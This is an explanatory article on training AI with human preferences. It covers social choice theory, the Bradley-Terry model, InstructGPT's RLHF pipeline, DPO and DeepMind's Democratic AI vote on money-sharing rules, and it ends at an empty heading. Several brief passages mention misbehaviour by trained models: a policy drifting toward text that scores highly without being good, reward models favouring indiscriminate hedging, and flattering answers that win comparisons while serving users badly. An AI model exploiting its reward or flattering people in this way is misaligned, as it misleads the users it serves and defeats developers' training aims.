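# Voting on whole policies and comparing single answers: two ways to train AI on human preferences

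## Background: what people judge and how their judgements are combined

AI developers use human judgements to decide how their systems should behave, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator, someone a company pays or asks to judge a model's outputs, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single numerical score, and then train the AI to produce outputs that score highly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the primary strategy OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google use to make their language models more capable and controllable.

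Other methods have people judge something larger than a single answer. Researchers have had participants vote on a rule for sharing money after playing under it, or approve a program that had learned from their own choices. Companies have asked the public which written principles a model should follow. All these methods are forms of preference elicitation, meaning any procedure that gets people to state or reveal which options they prefer. In all of them, people disagree, and one system has to serve everyone.

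### Eliciting, combining, training

Suppose a developer wants a program to plan dinners that three housemates will like. The developer first has to elicit judgements, for example by asking each housemate whether curry or soup would be better tonight. The developer then has to combine the answers when they conflict, and turn the result into a training signal, a number or label that changes what the program does tomorrow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, describes the same path for language models, from elicited judgements to a learned objective and then to a policy, the complete rule by which a system acts in every situation.

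Doing one stage well does not make up for doing another badly. Elicitation can fail before anyone combines the judgements. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that people find natural to give, that carries information about their values, and that developers can train on. Open comments are natural and informative, but in 2024 developers had no good way to train on them. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be easy and would produce usable data, but it would reveal nothing about what they want. Problems can also arise in training, after the judgements are combined. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model may combine judgements acceptably and still produce a policy that does not reflect them, because training can turn a small gap in score into a large change in behaviour.

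An aggregation rule turns many people's judgements into one decision or score. Companies usually practise RLHF without writing one down. Their developers choose a loss function, the formula that measures a reward model's errors during training, and that choice determines how conflicting judgements are weighed against each other. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) therefore treat loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

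A routine step in preparing the data can change which voting rule is applied. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace divided opinions about a pair of answers with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model, so a split of 51 to 49 gets the same label as a split of 99 to 1. This ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Conitzer and colleagues would prefer developers to choose the rule explicitly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of answers, the chosen voting rule merges the rankings, and only the merged ranking is used to train the reward model.

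### Five things to judge

The housemates could judge one output: tonight's menu, set against another menu for tonight. The question takes seconds, and a stranger could answer it.

People could judge a sequence of actions, such as a whole week of shopping, cooking and leftovers. A week of dinners can be bad even if each dinner is good, for example if all seven are curry. For a chatbot, the sequence could be a whole conversation or months of interactions with the same user. Conitzer and colleagues list both as things people might evaluate.

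A policy is larger still, because it covers what the program would serve on any night, whatever is in the fridge and whoever comes to dinner. Nobody can examine all of that, so judges have to rely on a description, a sample of cases or a period of living with the program. Two people who approve the same policy may know different parts of it.

People can also judge mechanisms, which are rules that turn the actions of several people into outcomes for each of them. Suppose each housemate pays what she likes into a kitty, and the program decides how much food each gets back. The housemates' own conduct is then part of what they are judging. Giving everyone equal portions regardless of payment sounds fair but may leave the kitty empty, and the housemates couldn't tell this from reading a menu. Developers can also train mechanisms. An and Du review neural networks that take auction bids as input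 and determine who gets what and at what price.

Finally, the housemates could judge a written principle, such as "never serve the same dish two nights running". They might agree on the wording without settling who applies it, and Halpern and colleagues note that somebody must still use discretion when principles conflict.

In RLHF, annotators judge single answers, but the developer uses those judgements to choose a policy. The reward model therefore has to generalise in three ways, according to Halpern and colleagues: from the answers annotators saw to answers they didn't see, from the requests in the data to new requests, and from the annotators to everyone else. When people vote on a whole policy instead, a voter who has seen it handle a dozen cases still has to make the first two generalisations herself.

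### Who judges, and under what conditions

There are five things to establish about any such procedure: what is judged, who judges it, what experience they have had of it, what they stand to gain or lose, and which aggregation rule combines their answers.

Conitzer and colleagues observe that past projects recruited their judges through labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. These judges may overlap little with the people a system affects.

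A person who has eaten the dinners for a month has more experience to judge from than one who has only read the menus, but more exposure does not always give better evidence. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are on offer. The software infers that the user prefers Doritos, but the user would rather eat something healthier and is giving in to habit.

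A paid annotator who will never use the product has little reason to cheat or to take much care. A person who must live with the result will probably think harder, but also has a motive to exaggerate. That motive depends on how the ratings are combined as well as on the stakes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate an answer from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the average. Two of them rate it 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, which would make the average 5, but by reporting 0 she lowers the average to 4, closer to her own view. If the developer took the median instead, the result would be 6 either way and she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

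### From choices to scores

A pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two options is better, yields only a win and a loss. To get scores out of many such judgements, developers commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model. This is the assumption that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

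If curry has a score of 2 and soup has a score of 1, the model predicts that curry wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Fitting the model means calculating scores from comparison results. If curry won 75 comparisons out of 100 against soup, its best-fitting score exceeds soup's by the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.10.

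*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon and colleagues, 2020) applies the formula to comparisons between whole sequences of actions rather than single answers, and extends it to demonstrations and corrections by treating each as a choice from a set of possible behaviours. This version multiplies the scores by a number, β, that represents how reliably the judge picks the better option. At β = 0 the judge is equally likely to pick either option, and at β = 3 the one-point gap between curry and soup gives curry a 95 per cent chance of being picked. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model of choice. In principle, a researcher could fit it to choices between policies.

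A 75 to 25 result could come from one hesitant person answering a hundred times, or from 75 people who always want curry and 25 who always want soup. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is reasonable for the one hesitant person, but it fits poorly when 25 people consistently want soup.

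### Majorities, cycles and points

Majority vote picks whichever of two options more people prefer. With three or more options, a natural extension is to look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. There may be none. Suppose the housemates add pizza to the list and rank the dinners like this:

| Housemate | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
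| Ana | curry | soup | pizza |
| Ben | soup | pizza | curry |
| Carla | pizza | curry | soup |

Curry beats soup by two votes to one, soup beats pizza by two to one, and pizza beats curry by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The majority votes don't produce a consistent ranking of the three dishes, even though each housemate has one.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the house votes first on curry against soup and then on the winner against pizza, pizza wins. If it starts with soup against pizza, curry wins. The dinner that enters last wins, and the same would hold for three policies in a cycle that people compared two at a time.

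The Borda count avoids the circle by adding up points. With n options, each voter gives n − 1 points to her favourite, n − 2 to the next and so on down to 0, so an option's total is the number of times voters rank it above another option. In the housemates' case, every dinner gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so all three tie. Bradley-Terry scores for the same nine comparisons are also equal, so the model predicts an even chance in each pairing, although the real split is two to one. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count.

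The Borda count does not always choose the Condorcet winner when one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. Candidate C beats each of the others head to head, including B by 11 votes to 10. But B wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38, because all 21 voters rank B above D, whereas only 14 rank C above D. The Borda count reflects the margin in each head-to-head contest, while Condorcet's test considers only who wins. Voting theorists have disagreed about which is right since the eighteenth century.

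The choice of rule can matter even more when the ballots contain a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues construct an election in which four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. From these same ballots, the Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant run-off, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices, elects A by 12 to 11. Ranked Pairs, which here breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, elects B.

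### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking must do so too. The second is that no one person's preferences may always prevail. The third is that the collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two relative to each other.

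Arrow's theorem applies to options of any kind; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) mentions policies and public projects alongside candidates. The theorem therefore still applies when people are asked about whole policies. It leaves several ways to combine their judgements, but each has a drawback.

With only two options, majority vote meets every condition, though someone has to choose the two options. With more, majority vote still works if preferences follow a suitable pattern. For example, the housemates might disagree only about how hot the curry should be, with each liking it less the further it is from her favourite strength. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, majorities never cycle and the median voter's favourite wins.

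The Borda count works for any set of rankings because it drops the condition that the choice between A and B may depend only on how voters rank A against B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one voter ranks four options ABCD and two rank them BACD. B leads A by 8 points to 7. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, perhaps deliberately to help A, B falls to 6 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

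Arrow's proof also applies only to rankings, and people can give more information than that. If voters grade each option from "excellent" down to "poor", choosing the option with the best median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated to apply to grades. This works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by each grade. Amartya Sen found a similar limit for numerical measures of how much people want things. They avoid the impossibility only if one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's, so that there is a fact about whether Ana's wish for curry outweighs Ben's dislike of it.

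## InstructGPT and pairwise feedback on answers

Before companies trained chatbots on pairwise comparisons, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train programs on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't easily demonstrate it or define it in a formula. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which was better.

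### Comparing clips of behaviour

Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. They could choose either clip, call a tie or press "can't tell". The instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it, ignoring how the program had got into its situation. Before judging an Atari game, contractors played it for five minutes.

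Three processes ran at the same time. The program acted, producing new clips, and trained to raise its predicted reward. People compared some of those clips, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula, and a clip's score was the sum of the rewards for each moment in it. The researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better.

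On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained with about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as programs trained on the tasks' real scoring formulas. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people gave credit for catching up with a car as well as for passing it.

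The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. They asked for comparisons rather than scores throughout because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips.

In one test, Christiano and colleagues used computer-generated judgements and collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had learned from clips of early, clumsy play, so it was a poor guide to later play. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

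### One prompt through the three steps

Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model it had trained to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often failed to do what users asked. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

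One of the prompts OpenAI gives to illustrate customers' requests is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The example below uses this prompt to show the training from start to finish. The answers and scores are hypothetical, but the formulas and the weight of the penalty are OpenAI's.

In the first step, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result is the starting model for everything that follows. Suppose it can give only two answers to the career prompt. Answer A lists five specific ideas, such as asking for a different kind of project or teaching a junior colleague. Answer B is a paragraph of encouragement with no list. The model writes A 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent.

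In the second step, contractors ranked answers that the model had written. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI showed them between four and nine answers to a prompt at once, then split each ranking into pairs that recorded which of two answers ranked higher. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer and gives a score r. Its loss on one pair is:

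loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, so σ(…) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the contractor's actual choice. The loss is small if the reward model gave that choice a high probability and large if it gave it a low one.

Suppose the reward model at first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The predicted chance that A wins is then σ(−0.3), or about 43 per cent, and the loss is 0.85. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss, which raises A's score relative to B's. If the scores end up at 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. A wider gap would reduce the loss on this pair further, but the same parameters also have to fit the rankings for some 33,000 prompts, and in some of those a contractor may have preferred encouragement to a list.

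Pairs from the same ranking resemble one another. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. OpenAI therefore processed all the pairs from each ranking together and averaged their losses.

The third step is reinforcement learning, and no human judges the answers in it. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training maximises the average of this quantity:

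r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, and π_start(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have done so. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is there because the reward model learned mostly from answers that the starting model tends to write. Its scores are less reliable for unfamiliar text, and without a penalty the policy could drift towards text that scores highly without being any good. The number β sets the strength of the penalty (the β in the previous section, which measured a judge's reliability, is a different quantity). OpenAI set it at 0.02.

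Suppose training has raised the probability of A from 30 to 90 per cent. The penalty on A is 0.02 × log(0.9/0.3), or about 0.02, which lowers its total to 1.48. B has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and its total rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. A's total is still much higher, so training continues to favour it.

The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, later built a training method of their own. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). With β at 0.02, dividing by β multiplies every difference in score by 50. For the career prompt, that has these consequences:

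| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share of comparisons that A wins | Probability of A under the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | over 99.9% |

Even if contractors preferred A by a very small margin, the best policy would give A nearly every time. This is the amplification that Halpern and colleagues warned about. Actual training stops short of the optimum, and a network can't change one answer without affecting others, so the effect is weaker than the table suggests. But nothing in the objective rewards the model for giving A and B in proportion to the number of people who prefer each.

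Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so OpenAI added another term to the training objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text well. This recovered most of the lost performance, and the final InstructGPT models were trained with this term.

### The contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It chose them with a screening test in which candidates flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political text, ranked sets of answers, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own flags and rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Candidates also said which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. Nineteen contractors later answered an anonymous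 survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent.

During training, OpenAI asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. For borderline cases in the evaluation, it suggested imagining which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Contractors could also ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

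Ouyang and colleagues report using 33,207 prompts to train the reward model but don't give the total number of comparisons. Each prompt produced six to 36 pairs, so the contractors' rankings covered roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties.

The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, so the contractors' rate doesn't suggest careless work. Still, a second contractor would have reversed roughly one judgement in four, either by mistake or because the two wanted different things. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the data doesn't record disagreement for most prompts.

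### What the training achieved

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers in 71 per cent of comparisons when OpenAI gave GPT-3 some examples of good answers to imitate. In the result that drew the most attention, contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

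On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3, 21 per cent of the time compared with 41 per cent. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses when the prompt asked for respectful language, but without that request the advantage disappeared. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests for social bias.

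Most of the people who judged these comparisons had also provided the rankings used to train the model, which could have biased the results in its favour. OpenAI therefore hired a second group who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the judgements of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the fifth group with 69.6 per cent. So the model had learned more than the quirks of particular workers. But the second group came from the same two suppliers, and its approval is weak evidence about people who don't do this kind of work.

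### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they had not trained the model on human values in general. The contractors who judged the answers were paid and followed instructions that the researchers wrote, so the model also learned OpenAI's preferences. OpenAI's customers determined which situations the training covered, because they supplied most of the prompts. They were an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

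Instructions to the people who rank answers can affect a policy's answers on subjects that neither they nor the researchers considered. When a prompt asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer and offered several theories about how the sock might help. It also hedged about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. The researchers suspected that they had partly caused this hedging. They had told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging in general.

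The researchers also doubted that an average of contractors' preferences is always the right target. They suggested that developers might give more weight to annotators from a minority group when the text mainly affects that group. They raised the possibility of models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but noted that such models might still affect everyone else. They thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone, or whose compromises everyone would accept.

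### The case for judging single answers

Despite these reservations, the method spread, partly because it is cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of clips took five hours of work, worth about $36 at the American minimum wage. Ranking written answers takes longer, but InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2 per cent of the computing power needed for GPT-3's original training. According to Ouyang and colleagues, this fine-tuning did more for users than making the model a hundred times larger.

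The judgements are also concrete, because annotators can see everything they are judging, while people voting on a whole policy cannot. An annotator can often tell that one answer is better without being able to write it herself or explain why. In earlier work, people trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by choosing between pairs of short video clips, without having to define a backflip.

This matters most for open-ended language. Generating text and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's data, and nobody has a formula for judging a short story. Classification and question answering, which are easier to check automatically, made up only about 18 per cent. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks that lean towards tasks that are easy to check. Contractors preferred InstructGPT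 to the FLAN version in 78 per cent of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79 per cent.

The training also carried over to kinds of requests that the annotators had rarely worked on. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English and little of it concerned computer code, yet InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. OpenAI didn't measure this systematically, and the model sometimes replied in English to a request in another language. Still, the method would be far too expensive if people had to judge every kind of request separately, so even partial generalisation counts strongly in its favour.

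An annotator can't see how an answer will be used. Early in the project, OpenAI asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. OpenAI instead asked about things a contractor could check in the text itself, such as whether it contained violence or denigrated a protected group. That was sensible, but it left consequences out of the feedback, so an answer that pleases its reader now and serves her badly later, as flattery does, can win every comparison.

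### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF in this form is cumbersome because developers have to train several models and have one of them generate new text throughout the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

Their method starts from the formula for the best policy, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_start × exp(r/β). That formula goes from scores to a policy, and they turned it round to go from a policy to scores:

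r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one. Calculating it would mean summing over every text the model could write, which is impractical. But Z(x) is the same for every answer to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels out. Developers can therefore treat β log(π / π_start) as an answer's score and put it straight into the loss that they would have used for a reward model:

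loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π_start(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)))

For the career prompt, the model starts at 30 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that A wins is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 this time and training moves the model to 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. A's probability has doubled, while B's has fallen to four-sevenths of what it was. The difference between their implied scores is now 0.63, which raises the predicted chance that A wins to 65 per cent and lowers the loss to 0.43. The contractor's choice has changed the policy directly. The penalty for drifting still applies, because the formula measures every change against the starting model.

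In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and at least matched it in summarising and answering single questions. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), dropping the reward model and the reinforcement learning makes training more stable and much simpler to implement.

DPO changes how developers use people's judgements, but annotators still compare pairs of answers, and the loss still assumes that one set of scores explains everybody's choices. The basic version also learns from a fixed batch of comparisons, usually between answers that the starting model wrote. The endless Pong rallies are a reason to be careful about using a fixed batch, although they arose in a different kind of training.

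### Human comparisons in current training

Pairwise comparisons have outlasted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) describe them as the basic signal in RLHF and in the variants that followed DPO. They also call the collection of human labels a key bottleneck, because a person's judgement often costs much more than another answer from the model. They propose generating many answers to each prompt and paying people to compare only the pairs that would be most informative for training. In experiments with film reviews and with a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers, models trained on pairs chosen this way did better than models trained on the same number of labels for pairs chosen by common rules of thumb.

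Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons. In the approach Rafailov and colleagues describe, people write a short rubric, for example on what makes an answer harmless, and a model applies it to pairs of answers to produce as many labels as the developer wants. People still decide what the rubric contains, but they no longer look at most of the answers. The labels can be used in the same training as before, since neither a reward model nor the DPO loss depends on who made the choice.

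For some tasks, a developer can replace human comparisons with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a sum with the known result, and use success or failure as the reward. This avoids annotators' mistakes and disagreements, but someone still has to choose the tests, and the method works only where software can detect success. There is no such test for advice to someone who has lost enthusiasm for their career, so a developer who wants to improve that advice still needs a judgement from a person, or from a model that applies a person's rubric.

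## Democratic AI and voting on a rule for sharing money

Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind tried a method they called Democratic AI, in which the people judging a policy were also subject to it, unlike the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers. People played an investment game for real money under two different rules for sharing the proceeds, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained a neural network to design a sharing rule that would win such votes.

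### One round under three sharing rules

Four strangers play together online. In each round, every player receives some coins, called an endowment. One player, the head player, always gets 10. The other three, the tail players, all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8 coins in the unequal versions of the game and 10 in the equal version. The game assigns these roles at random. Each player privately chooses how many coins to put into a common fund and how many to keep. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a referee, usually a computer program, divides it among the players.

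Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The head player puts in 5 and each tail player puts in all 4. The fund receives 17 coins and grows to 27.2.

Koster and colleagues used three sharing rules from political philosophy as baselines. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed, on the principle that people are responsible for their choices but not for what they started with. The head player gave half of her coins and the others gave all of theirs, so under this last rule she receives half as much as each of them.

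| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins she kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

These figures assume fixed contributions, but players respond to the rule. Under strict egalitarian sharing, each coin the head player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to her, so she would do better to keep all 10 and finish the round with 14.8. She would also do better to keep everything under the liberal egalitarian rule, finishing with 10 coins instead of 8.9. She gains from contributing only under the libertarian rule. If she contributed nothing under the liberal egalitarian rule, each tail player's payout would fall from 7.8 to 6.4, which is no more than they get under the libertarian rule.

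Real players behaved roughly in line with this arithmetic. In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell from round to round under strict egalitarian sharing and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players soon learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the others were poorer. A designer who wants votes therefore has to please the three poorer players without discouraging the richest one from contributing.

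### Twenty rounds, then one vote

Koster and colleagues recruited players in Britain and the United States through crowdsourcing platforms. Each group first played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under referee A and ten under referee B. One referee applied the AI-designed rule and the other a rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. Nobody explained either rule, so the players had to work them out from what everyone had contributed and received, which they saw after each round.

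Each player then voted once for A or B, and the group played four more rounds for money with the same endowments as before. Participants earned up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. This made judgements expensive to collect, since each participant supplied only one per session, while a contractor in the clip-comparison experiments of Christiano and colleagues supplied one every few seconds. But each vote came from someone who had earned money under both rules and was about to earn more under one of them.

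The referee for the last four rounds was chosen by a lottery equivalent to drawing one of the four players' ballots at random. If three players voted for A and one for B, the lone dissenter still had a 25 per cent chance of getting B. Each vote shifted the chance by 25 percentage points, however the others voted, so no player could gain in those rounds by voting for the referee she liked less. Under majority rule, a player's vote would have made no difference when the other three agreed.

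Koster and colleagues nonetheless say that people preferred their rule by majority, meaning a majority of all votes added up across groups.

### Virtual players

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can play, so the researchers first built virtual players, neural networks trained to imitate how people act in the game. Each virtual player receives the four endowments, the contributions in the last round and the payouts, and has a memory of earlier rounds. It outputs a probability for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins. The training data came from pilot experiments with about 4,000 participants, some of whom had played under earlier versions of the AI-designed rule. The researchers checked the networks' predictions against how 384 other people played.

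The virtual players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot experiments, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each referee had paid her relative to her endowment. Koster and colleagues turned this into a formula:

P(vote for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

R_A is the player's payout divided by her endowment, summed over the ten rounds under referee A, and R_B is the same sum under B. If a tail player with an endowment of 4 receives four more coins from A than from B over the ten rounds, R_A exceeds R_B by 1 and she has an 80 per cent chance of voting for A. A head player would need ten more coins from A to reach the same probability. The researchers tried a wide range of values in place of 1.4 and got similar sharing rules.

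This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with payouts as scores and 1.4 as the measure of how reliably the judge picks the better option. Democratic AI and RLHF are therefore based on the same assumption about how a difference in value affects people's choices. But voters in Democratic AI judge ten rounds under a rule instead of one answer, as in RLHF, and their own payouts depend on that rule.

They also differ in where the scores come from. OpenAI's reward model learned a single score per answer for all the contractors, whereas Koster and colleagues wrote a formula that gives each rule a separate score for each player. In the example above, the liberal egalitarian rule scores higher than the libertarian rule for the tail players and lower for the head player. The players' disagreement stays visible in these scores until the votes are added up.

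However, the formula counts only what the referee pays, not the coins a player kept. A head player who contributes nothing and keeps 10 coins a round has an R of zero, although she may finish richer than a head player who invests everything. The researchers chose this measure based on evidence from the pilot experiments, but using it meant that the training maximised a stand-in for people's votes, much as RLHF maximises a stand-in for annotators' choices.

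### Training a rule to win votes

To train the rule, Koster and colleagues needed an opponent for it to beat. They built a family of sharing rules with two adjustable settings, v and w:

payout = v × relative part + (1 − v) × absolute part

absolute part = 1.6 × (w × own contribution + (1 − w) × average contribution of the others)

The relative part has the same form, but uses contributions as fractions of endowments and rescales the result so that the payouts add up to the fund. When w is 1, a player's payout depends on her own contribution and not on the others' average. Setting v to 0 then gives the libertarian rule, and setting it to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule. When w is ¼, the rule is strict egalitarian sharing, because everyone receives the same amount whatever the value of v.

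Koster and colleagues ran elections between these rules with virtual players as the voters. Their preprint reports that the liberal egalitarian rule beat every other, with 53 per cent of the votes against the libertarian rule and about 65 per cent against rules with w at 0, which pay people only for what others contribute. They found no Condorcet cycles and chose the liberal egalitarian rule, the Condorcet winner in this simulated electorate, as the opponent.

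The network that designs the new rule receives the four players' endowments and contributions in the current round and outputs each player's share of the fund. It has no memory of earlier rounds and treats players the same whichever seat they occupy. At each of 10,000 training steps, the researchers simulated 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule. They paired the games, calculated the expected votes of the 2,048 virtual players, and adjusted the network to win more of them. Training used about 20 million virtual votes in total.

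Training maximised the total number of votes for the rule, not the number of groups in which it won a majority. In a group of three tail players and one head player, a program trained only to win majorities could ignore the head player entirely, whereas a vote total gives her vote the same weight as anyone else's.

After training the rule, the researchers tested it on new people, and they could add the new games to the data and repeat the cycle. The test was essential because, during training, the virtual players had to predict how people would react to rules no one had yet played under. A reward model faces the same difficulty with unfamiliar text.

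### The rule that emerged

The AI-designed rule broadly follows the liberal egalitarian principle, paying people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. But it returns almost nothing to a player who contributes less than about half. In the round above, if the head player cut her contribution from 5 coins to 2, the liberal egalitarian rule would still pay her 1.4 coins, while the AI-designed rule would pay her almost nothing.

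The rule combines ideas usually held by opposing political camps. Poorer players do well under it, as they do under other progressive schemes, and free riders do badly. In the researchers' comparison, it struck a good balance between how much the group earned and how equally the players shared it. Because the network had no memory, the researchers could draw the whole rule as a surface on a chart, showing the head player's share for each combination of contributions. They had limited the network partly so they could inspect its rule and partly to stop it from tracking individuals.

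When everybody has the same endowment, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, since both return 1.6 times what each person put in. The AI-designed rule still differed from them because it paid generous contributors more than their own coins had earned, according to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field by many of the same researchers. They suggest that people therefore learned sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

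### How people voted
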